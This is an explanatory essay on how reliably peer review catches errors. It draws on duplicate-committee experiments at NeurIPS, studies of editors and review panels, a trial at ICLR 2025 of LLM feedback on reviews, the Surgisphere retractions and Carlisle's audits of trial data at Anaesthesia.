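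Authors' behaviour may also have distorted the results. Some told the organisers they would write a detailed reply only for the copy with the better scores, and for 50 papers the authors commented on that copy alone. This could have widened the gap between the committees, although only two of the 50 papers were accepted. It may also help explain why committees accepted 22.7% of duplicated papers but 25.8% of the others.

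Better evidence may already be public, since both sets of reviews are available for every duplicated paper that the conference accepted. Someone could list the errors each committee reported, check them against the paper, and count the real ones that only one committee reported. That would take an expert in each paper's subject, but it would show far more clearly than the verdicts do what the second committees found.

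### How much of a score is opinion

Cortes and Lawrence went back to the 2014 data in 2021 to find out why the committees had disagreed. They split each reviewer's score into three parts, much as Goldberg and colleagues later did with ratings of reviews:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own view of this paper

They fitted this model to about 6,000 scores. The variance, which measures how much each part contributes to the spread of scores, was 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for the reviewer's own view. A conference can correct for leniency, and the other two parts are almost equal, so they concluded that about 50% of the remaining variation in scores is subjective.

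That figure includes more than differences in taste, because the subjective part of the model is anything that one reviewer thinks and the others don't. This could be one reviewer finding the topic dull, but it could also be one reviewer checking the main proof, seeing that it fails, and giving the paper a 3 while the others, who didn't check, give it a 7. If all the reviewers overlook the broken proof, their high scores go into the shared part and count as evidence of quality.

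Cortes and Lawrence wrote that two committees that picked papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. They argued that if a conference is going to make errors, it may do better with varied ones, so that it doesn't turn away the same kind of paper every time. In a later talk, *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, Lawrence concluded, "Inconsistent errors are better than consistent errors". Varied errors also make a second review more useful, because a second committee can only correct mistakes that it doesn't share with the first.

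*APRES* (2026) repeated the NeurIPS comparison with AI reviewers and found them more consistent than the human committees. That result calls for caution, because some of the comparisons were between two runs of the same model, which could easily miss the same flaws both times.

The 50% is probably too low for a single reviewer. Cortes and Lawrence checked it against the duplicated papers, where the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55, close to the 0.50 that they took from the model. But 0.50 is what the model implies for two individual reviewers. Averaging three reviewers cancels out much of what is peculiar to each, so the model implies a correlation between committees of

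1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27 ÷ 3) ≈ 0.75

The committees agreed much less than that. The correlation in the 2021 data was 0.59, but after adjusting for averaging, Huang finds that only about 26% to 32% of the variation in one reviewer's scores is shared with reviewers on the other committee. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) found a similar correlation of 0.31 between reviewers' scores for the same paper at ACL 2025, a conference on language technology.

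One possible explanation is that reviewers on the same committee influence each other. Huang argues that when reviewers converge during discussion, their agreement is wrongly counted as paper quality in a model of this kind. If so, agreement among three reviewers is weaker evidence of a paper's quality when they have discussed it than when they have never spoken.

Cortes and Lawrence also simulated the conference, treating half of each score as subjective and assigning three reviewers to each paper. In the simulation, a second committee accepted about 62% of the papers the first had chosen, compared with about 50% in the real experiment. They did not treat this gap as a failure of the model, because each real committee had accepted only about 40 papers and they thought the true figure could be anywhere from 38% to 64%. Adding reviewers made the simulated decisions more consistent, but each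 one helped less than the one before.

### Later experiments

There has been at least one other experiment like the two at NeurIPS, although Huang calls those two the only direct measurements of how often a different set of reviewers would change a decision. *The ESA 2018 Track B Experiment* (Bast, 2018) describes how a European algorithms conference had two 12-person committees each review every submission to one of its tracks.

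No conference seems to have repeated the design in 2025 or 2026. It requires a lot of extra reviewing, which increased NeurIPS's reviewing workload by about 10% in 2021. Conferences now mostly experiment with AI assistance for reviewers. ICML 2026 randomly assigned some reviewers to rules that either banned AI or allowed limited AI help, and Kim and colleagues found almost no effect on decisions (27.0% of papers were accepted under the ban and 26.5% under the rule allowing limited help). For its own 2026 experiment, NeurIPS planned to have reviewers work either alone or with one of two kinds of AI assistance, and to have area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which was which. These assessments are ratings, so they have the same weaknesses as other ratings.

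Huang used public scores for 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR, another machine learning conference, between 2017 and 2025 to estimate how much of each score reflected the paper and how much reflected the reviewer. He then simulated two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend over the nine years. Increasing each committee from two reviewers to four reduced disagreement by only 5 to 8 percentage points.

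He also tested the method against NeurIPS 2021, where papers usually had four reviewers. It predicted 21.9% disagreement, while the actual figure, excluding withdrawn papers, was 26.6%. Allowing for some randomness in the area chairs' decisions raised the prediction to 25.7%. The method may therefore be accurate enough to track how often verdicts would change. It cannot show whether reviewers missed errors, because it uses only scores and decisions.

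### What both committees missed

If neither committee notices a flaw, the paper may be among the 99 that both accepted or, if both rejected it for other reasons, among the 462 that both rejected. Either way, it counts as an agreement. Estimating the number of such flaws would require each committee's list of errors and the number of errors that appear on both lists.

The only lists of this sort in the published 2021 results are of papers that reviewers flagged for ethics review, over concerns such as privacy or discrimination. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with only three in common. The method that Petersen used for fish and Pólya suggested for proofreading, now usually called capture-recapture, multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the overlap:

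23 × 22 ÷ 3 ≈ 169

The committees flagged 42 different papers between them, so this would mean that another 127 papers deserved a flag and got none.

That number is not believable, because the method works only if every flag is correct. Beygelzimer and colleagues say reviewers were unsure which papers to flag, so many flags may have been false alarms. Two committees are unlikely to raise the same false alarm, so false alarms lengthen the lists without adding much to the overlap. If ten flags on each list were mistaken and the three shared ones were right, the estimate would drop to 13 × 12 ÷ 3, or 52.

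As in proofreading, the estimate could also be too low if both committees caught the same obvious cases. With an overlap of three papers, one paper makes a big difference to the estimate. Two shared flags would have given 253, and four would have given 127.

The small overlap means that either each committee missed most of the papers that deserved a flag, or most of the flags were undeserved, or both.

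Reviewers of scientific papers probably err more by missing problems than by raising false ones. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists judge individual criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. On average, a human reviewer made only 25.8% of the criticisms that another reviewer of the same paper had made. Yet the scientists considered 92% of the criticisms from a paper's best reviewer correct, and 79% of those from its worst. So reviewers overlap little mainly because they notice different things, and a second reviewer usually has something valid to add.

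The same figures suggest that reviewers leave out a lot. Under capture-recapture, a reviewer who repeats about 26% of a colleague's points is estimated to make about 26% of all possible points. Two reviewers would then leave out about 55% of them, and more if some are harder to notice than others. However, many of these points are suggestions rather than errors, and editors often choose reviewers for their different expertise, which would reduce the overlap.

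Serious errors can be much harder to find than that. In their ICML study, Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment at a large machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. If every reviewer has a one in 79 chance of finding such a flaw, two committees of four reviewers each would both miss it about 90% of the time.

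## Editors, chairs and panels who decide from other people's reviews

Editors, area chairs and grant panels work mostly from other people's reviews, but they can open the paper themselves and may find a flaw that every reviewer missed. They might also act on an error that only one reviewer reported. But they can do harm if they side with the majority against the one reviewer who was right.

### How far editors follow their reviewers

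Kravitz, Franks and colleagues (2010), in *Editorial Peer Reviewers' Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, studied decisions at the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* (JGIM) from 2004 to 2008. The journal's editors screened the 6,213 manuscripts it received in that period and sent 2,264 to outside reviewers, usually two or three for each paper.

The reviewers agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. They recommended rejection in 28% of their reviews, and two reviewers who each rejected 28% of papers at random would disagree about rejection 40% of the time. Kravitz and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That corresponds to disagreeing about 36% of the time. Recommendations depended slightly more on the reviewer than on the paper.

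The editors nevertheless gave these recommendations a lot of weight.

| Reviewers' recommendations | Papers | Share that editors rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All said reject | 157 | 88.5% |
| Divided | 1,027 | 70.6% |
| None said reject | 1,080 | 20.3% |

With so few reviewers per paper, "divided" often means that one person objected. Jackson, Srinivasan and colleagues (2011) examined a year of submissions to the same journal in *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* and found that a single recommendation to reject cut the odds of acceptance by 88%. An added reviewer at JGIM who was alone in finding a serious flaw would therefore probably not have been outvoted, but one who was alone in raising a false alarm might have been just as persuasive.

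The editors also rejected 219 papers (the 20.3%) that no reviewer had recommended rejecting. Some of these may have had errors that the reviewers missed. But editors also turn down sound papers that they find unoriginal or of little interest to their readers. And some reviewers may have reported a serious error without recommending rejection, since they asked for major revisions in more than a third of the reviews that did not recommend it. Kravitz and colleagues did not analyse the reviewers' comments or give the editors' reasons, so we can't tell how many of the 219 rejections each explanation accounts for.

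Jackson and colleagues provide some evidence that priorities mattered. Reviewers at JGIM rated each paper on six qualities. When the researchers analysed all six together, ratings for interest to readers, originality and validity of conclusions each predicted acceptance, but those for study design, statistical analysis and clarity did not. If editors had mostly been rejecting papers for technical errors, design and statistics should probably have counted for more. This is weak evidence, because reviewers rated design on only a three-point scale and a low rating for validity could itself reflect an error. The ratings also came from reviewers, so they don't cover flaws that only the editor noticed.

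Even if the editors rejected all 219 papers for errors the reviewers had missed, they let through about 80% of the papers that no reviewer wanted to reject. Nobody has counted the errors in those.

Counting how often conference area chairs overrule their reviewers would leave the same ambiguity, because a chair who rejects a paper with high scores may have found a broken proof or may just think the result unimportant. Chairs do seem to depart from the scores to some extent, since Huang's simulation of NeurIPS 2021 became more accurate when it allowed for this. But the chairs surveyed that year were asked what they thought of the other committee's decision, not why they had overruled their own reviewers. A researcher could best look for their reasons in the meta-reviews, by counting the flaws that appear in the chair's summary but in none of the reviews.

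### A more favourable view of peer review

*Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026), written for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, synthesizes 52 published experiments that researchers ran inside working review systems at journals, conferences and funding agencies. Boudreau concludes that the evidence does not support the common view that peer review is highly ineffective, and argues that it is better at filtering out unacceptable papers than at ranking good ones.

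One of these experiments, by Johnston, Lowenstein and Ferriero (2007), tested how well editors filter papers on their own. At the *Annals of Neurology*, an associate editor read each of 351 new submissions and recommended whether to reject it. For a random three-quarters of the papers, a recommendation to reject was final. The rest went to outside reviewers regardless of the recommendation. The editors recommended rejecting about two-thirds of the papers in both groups. The journal accepted 9.5% of the papers when editors could reject them immediately and 12.5% when every paper went to reviewers, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewers rated the accepted papers' scientific and clinical impact about the same in both groups. Letting editors reject papers immediately cut the average decision time from 48 days to 18.

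The editors' early rejections saved a lot of reviewing without any visible loss. However, the journal accepted only 36 papers during the experiment, too few to reveal a modest difference in quality, and the reported results don't include a count of errors in those papers.

Citations at JGIM also suggest that editors can tell stronger papers from weaker ones. Jackson and colleagues divided each paper's citations by the average for the group. Papers that the editors rejected without review later scored 0.60, papers they rejected after review scored 0.87, and papers they accepted scored 1.56. But publication in JGIM may have brought the accepted papers extra readers, and a paper with a serious error can still be widely cited.

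Boudreau finds that paying reviewers or shortening their deadlines changes how quickly they respond but has little effect on their judgements. The choice of reviewer matters much more. In one experiment, small random differences in how close a reviewer's expertise was to a proposal changed scores by nearly a point. This suggests that a new review by someone with different expertise will add more than giving the first reviewer further instructions.

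The case against instructions is weaker than it looks. Based on editors' ratings, Boudreau counts the *BMJ* training trial among those that found no detectable improvement, but the trained reviewers at first found more of the planted errors. Boudreau also acknowledges that the experiments do not observe a paper's true quality, so they can show that reviewers' judgements are hard to change but not how many errors those judgements miss.

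### What discussion does to disagreement

Conference reviewers usually discuss a paper after submitting their reviews, and grant panels often meet. A reviewer who has found a flaw can then show it to the others, but the flaw could be overlooked if they persuade that reviewer to soften their view.

Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested whether the first reviewer to speak in a discussion influences the outcome. At ICML 2020 they selected 1,544 papers that looked borderline and on which reviewers disagreed. For a random 755 papers, they asked the most positive reviewer to start the discussion and later asked the most negative one to join in. For the other 789, they reversed the order. Asking both reviewers to take part kept the mix of participants similar, so that only the order differed. They did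 not tell reviewers or area chairs about the experiment.

Many reviewers did as they were asked. The most positive reviewer opened 53% of the discussions in the first group, where that reviewer was asked to begin, and 9% in the second. ICML accepted 21% of the papers in the first group and 25% in the second, the opposite of what we would expect if the first speaker swayed decisions. The difference was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 8 percentage points fewer acceptances in the first group to 1 point more, so a large advantage for the first speaker is unlikely.

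On a six-point scale, the average score barely changed in either group (up 0.01), but the spread of scores for each paper shrank by about a fifth as reviewers moved towards the middle. Reviewers who started with low scores raised them by more than those who started with high scores lowered theirs, although the low scorers had also started further from the average.

Moving to the middle makes sense when reviewers differ over taste, but when one of them has found a fatal flaw, everyone should move towards the lowest score. This may have happened for some papers, since rises in other papers' scores could have cancelled out the falls. Reviewers had also read the authors' replies by then, so the changes can't all be attributed to discussion. Because both groups discussed their papers, the trial can't show whether discussion leads to better decisions than no discussion.

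Agreement reached through discussion can also be misleading. Suppose three reviewers each give a score that differs from the paper's true quality by a random error with variance *v*. If the correlation between their errors is *r*, then

variance of the error in their average score = *v*(1 + 2*r*) ÷ 3

If three reviewers are independent, *r* is 0 and averaging their scores cuts the variance to a third. If they then talk and all settle on that average, their scores match, but the average is no more accurate than it was before they talked. If they all adopt one person's score instead, *r* is 1 and the average is no more accurate than that one score. Someone who sees only three matching scores can't tell which of these happened.

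Comparing several groups that discuss the same work can show whether discussion makes their judgments more reliable. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a study by Hofer and colleagues (2000) of doctors who reviewed the quality of medical care. When two doctors discussed a case, they agreed more with each other but no more with other pairs. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that judged the same 65 grant applications to the Academy of Finland, and found that panel discussion did not make the scores more reliable.

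Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, recorded what review panels said and how they scored. They formed four panels from 42 experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The panels drew on the same pool of 25 real cancer research applications. Three reviewers on each panel scored each of its applications from 1 (best) to 9 before the panel discussed the half with the best scores, as the NIH does. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, like kappa.

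| Scores | Agreement within a panel | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Discussion brought the members of each panel closer to agreement, but the panels then agreed less with one another. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores grew from 0.71 to 1.31 points.

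One application, filed under the pseudonym Molloy, shows how this can happen. Two panels gave it an average of 3.0 before meeting. In one, the three assigned reviewers had moved to 4 by the end of the discussion. The chair then remarked that the panel had raised "pretty serious concerns" and that 4 was a very good score, and all three changed to 5. The other panel's reviewers stayed at 3.0. The harsher panel may have found weaknesses that the other missed, which would make its discussion useful. But the final change from 4 to 5 followed a comment about what the score meant, with no new fact about the application. Pier and colleagues counted 71 exchanges in which panellists explained or challenged scores in this way.

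The study was small, and the increase in the gap between panels narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). Selection may explain part of the increase, because each panel discussed only applications that it had already scored well. This kept the early scores close together and left more room for them to spread out later. All 25 applications had also won funding, either immediately or after revision. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, warn against reading too much into near-zero agreement in mock reviews of top-quality proposals. Reviewers who can tell good proposals from bad ones may still disagree about which good one is best.

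In other cases, reviewers had little disagreement to resolve. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU’s Seventh Framework* reports that expert raters of European research grants mostly agreed before their consensus meetings, and that their separate scores were close to the final ones. Most reviewers surveyed by Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues (2020), in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, thought that discussion had clarified differing opinions. But Gallo and colleagues also cite estimates that discussion changes the funding outcome for only 10% to 13% of proposals. None of these studies counted errors found during discussion, so they can't rule out that it sometimes exposes an important flaw.

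### Seeing the first reader's verdict

Breast cancer screening offers a cleaner test of whether a second reader should know the first one's verdict, because cancers that appear later reveal many of the misses. Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues (2015), in *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading*, followed 87,487 screenings in the south of the Netherlands. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and the programme alternated monthly between hiding the first reader's decision from the second and showing it. Screening caught 83% of the cancers when the decision was hidden and 76% when it was shown. Hiding it also raised the rate of false alarms from 2.2% to 2.6% of women. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, found a different pattern among 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader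 wanted to recall a woman for more tests, a second reader who could see this was more likely to agree (75% against 70% at a woman's first screening). When the first reader saw no reason for a recall, the second reader recalled 2.3% of women whether or not they could see that decision. This suggests that seeing the first decision made second readers more likely to repeat a false alarm, but not a miss. However, the English study mostly compared different screening centres, so other differences between them may have hidden an effect.

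Mammography also gives something close to a conditional catch rate from ordinary work rather than planted errors. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 Dutch mammograms, each read blind by two radiologists. The first reader found 616 cancers and missed 250 that came to light within about two years. The second reader found 82 of those 250, or 33%. The first reader had found 71% of all 866 cancers, so if every cancer were equally easy to see, an equally good second reader should have found about 71% of the remainder. Some of the later cancers were probably not visible at the time, which would make the true conditional catch rate higher than 33%. The second reader also recalled another 530 women who turned out not to have cancer.

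### An AI that comments on human reviews

Conferences are now trying to improve reviews before area chairs weigh them. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest trial of this kind, run at ICLR 2025. The team built an AI system from five language models, all versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5. The system received the text of the paper and a review, but not the reviewer's scores. Two models drafted comments on the review, a third merged them, a fourth removed mistakes and nitpicks, and a fifth put the result into a standard format. Automated tests then blocked comments that only restated the review or gave no constructive suggestion.

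The researchers told the system to look for vague criticisms, for questions or misunderstandings that the paper already addressed, and for unprofessional remarks. They deliberately did not ask it to suggest new points for the review. It therefore audited the review, although it had the paper and could in principle have looked for errors the reviewer had missed.

The researchers randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for feedback. The system sent comments to 18,946 reviewers, usually three or four each. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the comments, and reviewers were free to ignore them. The system nearly always commented on vagueness. It rarely pointed out a misunderstanding, because the researchers let it do so only when it was certain and could quote the passage that proved the reviewer wrong.

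Reviewers changed 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. The changed reviews grew by an average of 80 words, and the researchers estimate that reviewers acted on about 18% of the feedback comments. Some changes were useful corrections. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. After feedback that the paper already included results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. Other changes needed less thought. A reviewer who had complained that a paper covered only image classification was given two sample questions about other visual tasks and pasted both into the review.

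Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. All 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the feedback they received, so the figure does not describe the average review. The revised versions also tended to be longer, which may have helped them, as padding helped reviews in the NeurIPS trial.

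Scores and decisions hardly changed. Before the authors replied, 8.1% of reviewers in the feedback group changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% in the control group, and the average score change did not differ significantly between the groups. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, which was also not a significant difference. Authors wrote 6% longer replies to reviewers in the feedback group, and those reviewers wrote slightly longer responses.

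Thakkar and colleagues' main results do not measure missed errors. Some reviewers who were asked to be more specific may have reread the paper and noticed a new problem. One reviewer who had called an assumption "strong" added a comparison with two earlier papers that had worked without it. But the researchers checked whether reviewers had followed the system's suggestions, not whether they had found anything new. A reviewer who had missed a broken proof could have followed every suggestion, written a clearer review and still recommended acceptance.

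## Retracted papers: who found the error, and what they looked at

A journal retracts a paper when it withdraws its support for the findings, usually because of misconduct or a serious error. Retracted papers are useful test cases because referees and editors accepted them before someone found a reason to withdraw them. If we know who found it and what they looked at, we can ask whether a second reader mainly needs more skill or different material.

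### Two papers from one database

In May 2020 two leading medical journals published studies of hospital patients with Covid-19 that used a database owned by Surgisphere, a small US company. The first, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) on 1 May, covered heart disease and blood-pressure drugs in 8,910 patients. The second, in *The Lancet* on 22 May, covered 96,032 patients on six continents and reported about 30% more deaths among those given the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine.

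The Lancet paper immediately led the World Health Organization to pause the hydroxychloroquine arm of a global trial, France to halt its own trials, and the UK regulator to stop a trial called COPCOV from enrolling more hospital staff. Some of COPCOV's researchers worked at the Mahidol Oxford Tropical Medicine Research Unit (MORU) in Thailand, which says they suspected early on that the data were flawed. They knew the subject well and had a strong reason to look for mistakes, because the paper had just stopped enrolment in their trial.

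By 25 May, *Peer review is not a form of quality control* (2020), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, linked to public criticisms of the Lancet paper. On 28 May James Watson, a statistician at MORU, and more than 200 other doctors and researchers sent the authors and The Lancet an open letter, *Concerns regarding the statistical analysis and data integrity* (2020). A second letter on 2 June, *Expression of concern regarding data integrity and results*, criticised the NEJM paper. Within a day, both journals published warnings about the papers. They retracted them about an hour apart on 4 June, 13 days after the Lancet paper was published and 34 days after the NEJM paper was.

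The letters set several of the papers' figures beside numbers from elsewhere.

| Paper | What it reported | What readers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Lancet | Covid-19 deaths in five Australian hospitals | Fewer deaths in the whole of Australia |
| Lancet | Cases and deaths in its African hospitals | These would be nearly 25% of Africa's cases and 40% of its deaths |
| NEJM | 706 patients in seven UK hospitals by 15 March | No London borough had more than 100 confirmed cases |
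| NEJM | 346 patients in three Turkish hospitals by 15 March | 191 confirmed cases in all of Turkey by 18 March |
| NEJM | Odds of death about 5 times higher for over-80s than for under-10s | Another study found odds about 76 times higher for over-80s than for under-20s |

Referees could have made these comparisons without Surgisphere's records by looking up the same national figures. Some of the other problems were visible in the Lancet paper itself. It did not name the hospitals or countries that supplied its data, and patients on different continents were improbably alike. The average daily dose of hydroxychloroquine was 100 mg above the US regulator's recommendation, although two-thirds of the data came from North American hospitals. Specialists in hospital records argued in *What Every Reader Should Know About Studies Using Electronic Health Record Data* that referees and editors should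 have spotted many of the two papers' flaws. NEJM's editor later said that the journal should have used reviewers familiar with large hospital datasets, according to an article on the website of 1619 Education.

We don't know what the referees wrote. The first open letter asked The Lancet to publish their comments, which would show whether any referee had raised these points. The referees are unlikely to have seen the raw data, since even the academic co-authors apparently had not. Mario Malički, a specialist in peer review, told The Hospitalist a year later that in practice referees and editors do not get to inspect raw data.

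Other experts also read the Lancet paper without seeing the problem. Retraction Watch's *A month after Surgisphere paper retraction, Lancet retracts, replaces hydroxychloroquine editorial* (2020) describes how Christian Funck-Brentano, a professor of clinical pharmacology in Paris, and a colleague wrote an editorial published alongside it. They cited the paper's results and warned about the drugs' risks to the heart. They were commenting on what the findings meant for patients, so they had little reason to ask whether the hospitals could have had so many patients.

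Suspicion led Watson's group to the error in the NEJM paper. The paper had been public for three weeks when the Lancet paper came out, and the group did not read it carefully for about another week. In an interview carried in Menzies School of Health Research's *Major research papers retracted over data controversy*, Watson explained that it was outside their field. They turned to it only after sending the first letter, because they had begun to distrust the database, and then saw that the UK numbers made no sense. A referee who received the paper in April had not been given that reason to doubt the data.

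### Why the refusal to share data settled the matter

Surgisphere answered at least one of the criticisms by saying it had mistakenly filed an Asian hospital under Australia, which would explain the surplus deaths in the Australian data. Outsiders could doubt this but could not disprove it from the published figures.

Sapan Desai's three co-authors on the Lancet paper then arranged an independent review, with the consent of Desai, who founded Surgisphere. The reviewers were to trace where the records came from, confirm that the database was complete and repeat the analyses. Surgisphere cited confidentiality and refused to transfer the full dataset, its client contracts or the full report of an earlier audit, so the reviewers withdrew. Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel wrote in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (2020) that they could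 "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources". In their letter to NEJM, quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *Retraction of Two Published Studies Related to COVID-19 From Lancet, NEJM* (2020), they admitted that not all the authors had had access to the raw data.

Malički pointed out that "no longer" implies they once could vouch for it. They had probably taken the data on trust from the start.

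*Surgisphere scandal* (2020), another post on Gelman's blog, quotes Richard Horton, The Lancet's editor, telling The New York Times that the paper was "a monumental fraud." The authors gave a narrower reason for retracting it, that nobody could check the data. The readers' comparisons had made an innocent explanation look unlikely, and the refusal meant Surgisphere could not show there was one. An editor could have asked before publication which authors had seen the patient records, and the answer would have been enough to hold the paper back.

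The Lancet has since introduced a version of that question. More than one author must now declare that they have directly accessed and verified the data, and if a company is involved, one of those authors must come from the academic team. For papers that use large datasets from ordinary medical care, at least one referee must know the dataset. Harlan Krumholz, a cardiologist at Yale, doubted that this would work for private databases, because no journal can audit them. The declaration means that more people have looked at the data, but they are still authors who want the paper published.

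### One checker, with and without the data

John Carlisle, a consultant anaesthetist in England and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, has better evidence on what access to data adds. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020), he reports his checks of all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them he obtained a spreadsheet with every measurement for every patient. For the others he had the manuscript and any supporting documents and earlier papers he could compare it with.

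| | With spreadsheet | Without spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 153 | 373 |
| Judged to contain false data | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| Judged fatally flawed ("zombie") | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

His table of results by country adds up to 68 and 7 trials with false data, one more in each group, which makes no practical difference.

Carlisle counted data as false if, for example, the authors had copied them from another paper, repeated them within the spreadsheet, reported impossible values or calculated them wrongly. He did not have to show intent to deceive. He called a trial a zombie if he thought a journal would have retracted it had the flaws come to light after publication.

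Spreadsheets helped Carlisle because they gave him far more to look at. A typical paper gives a mean and a standard deviation for about five characteristics of the patients at the start of the trial, such as age and weight, which makes about ten numbers. The median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. Carlisle coloured cells by value, sorted the columns and looked for repeated sequences. He could rarely tell whether any single number was true, but invented data often contain patterns that real patients would not produce.

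The comparison in the table is not a fair test, however, because Carlisle did not choose at random which trials to request spreadsheets for. Until early 2019 he asked for them only when something made him suspicious, such as earlier false data from the same authors, text copied from another paper or improbable summary figures. He obtained 16 this way and judged half of them false. From about March 2019 the journal asked for a spreadsheet with every trial from seven countries that submitted many manuscripts: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. Trials with spreadsheets therefore came disproportionately from authors he suspected or from these countries, and might have contained more false data anyway.

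The change of policy allows a fairer comparison. With Carlisle's table by country, we can compare all the trials from those seven countries across the two periods, whether or not they came with a spreadsheet.

| Trials from the seven countries | Before March 2019 | After March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 184 | 126 |
| With spreadsheet | 13 (7%) | 108 (86%) |
| Judged to contain false data | 12 (7%) | 50 (40%) |

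The same checker found false data about six times as often once nearly all the trials came with spreadsheets. Suspicion about particular trials cannot explain this rise, because both columns include every trial. The pattern also holds for China alone, where the checker found false data in 4 of 47 trials before the change and 23 of 49 after it. The overall rise is very large, though smaller than the more than twentyfold difference in the first table.

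Some of the increase could have other causes. The mix of authors may have changed, and Carlisle probably got better at reading spreadsheets with practice. Some of his findings may also have been false alarms, since he had no list of known errors to check them against, as researchers do when they plant errors in a paper. He acknowledged that the verdicts were his opinion, that he judged authors more harshly if they had submitted a zombie trial before, and that he might have been biased against trials from China and Egypt.

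One trial avoids most of these problems because Carlisle examined it first without its data and then with it. The journal provisionally accepted it in September 2018, and he edited it through five revisions without finding anything seriously wrong. It was published in March 2019, when spreadsheet requests became routine, and the journal asked for the data. The spreadsheet had 536 rows and 91 columns. When Carlisle sorted the rows by age, height and weight, he saw that whole segments were copies of one another, which five more readings of the manuscript would probably not have revealed. He spent more than 24 hours on the analysis.

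Even with the data, Carlisle did not always spot problems at first. He had the spreadsheet for another trial but did not notice its repeated sequences until the paper's fourth revision, when the authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data. Three other trials, all by the same authors, shared some patients whose age, height or weight differed from one trial to the next. He noticed this only when he compared the spreadsheets side by side while writing his own paper. He also wrote that he sometimes found false data on a second or third look, so he must have missed some, even though he was unusually thorough.

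A journal that requests data only when a manuscript looks odd can miss trials with false data. Carlisle tested one such screen, a statistical check on whether a trial's groups differed at the outset by more or less than chance would produce. Of the 73 trials he judged to contain false data, 61 passed at the threshold he considered. Bramley (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, reported a similar problem with later submissions to the same journal, *Anaesthesia*. The problematic trials all came from single centres and tended to have fewer authors, but nothing else reliably distinguished them from the rest, and finding them often depended on patient data. *Ask, and it shall be given you* describes how, for nine months from June 2023, the journal requested data and statistical code for every trial it sent to referees, so it did not have to guess which ones needed a closer look.

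Carlisle's discoveries did not always stop publication. He later found that 24 of the trials with false data had been published, including 15 of the zombie trials. *Anaesthesia* had published three of the 24, two of them after the authors corrected what he considered minor and unintentional errors. Authors could submit a rejected trial to another journal, and confidentiality rules prevented *Anaesthesia* from warning that journal's editors. Those editors would have had to find the flaw themselves, possibly without the spreadsheet.

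### When referees had raised the problem

Sometimes a referee notices the flaw and the journal publishes the paper anyway. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The effectiveness of peer review in identifying issues leading to retractions*, looked for such cases in the original reviews of papers that journals later retracted. They matched Retraction Watch's list of retractions with reviews that referees had chosen to record on the website Publons. They left out retractions for reasons that referees could hardly have detected, such as copyright claims or publishers' mistakes, which left 260 first-round reviews of 160 papers. Two people compared each review with the reason for the retraction, and a third settled their disagreements.

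Of the 260 reviews, 68 (26%) raised a problem related to the later retraction. One referee wrote that "some bands in different blots look very similar", and the journal eventually retracted the paper for image manipulation. Referees recommended rejection in 21 reviews (8%) and acceptance or minor changes in 128 (49%). For 15 papers, a referee praised the aspect that later led to the retraction.

For 59 of the 160 papers (37%), at least one review on file had raised the relevant problem. Zheng and colleagues report 30.9%, but their denominator counts some papers twice. Journals published all 59. They also published 13 papers for which every review on file had recommended rejection.

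An audit of the reviews could have helped with at most 59 of the 160 papers, and the auditor would still have had to recognise which of a referee's many complaints was the serious one. For the other 101, someone would have had to re-examine the paper or its data.

The 37% figure could be too low, because the researchers had only one review for 102 of the papers, and another referee may have raised the problem in a review that nobody uploaded. It could also be too high, because some retraction notices say only that the results were unreliable, and in those cases the researchers counted any doubt about the results as a warning.

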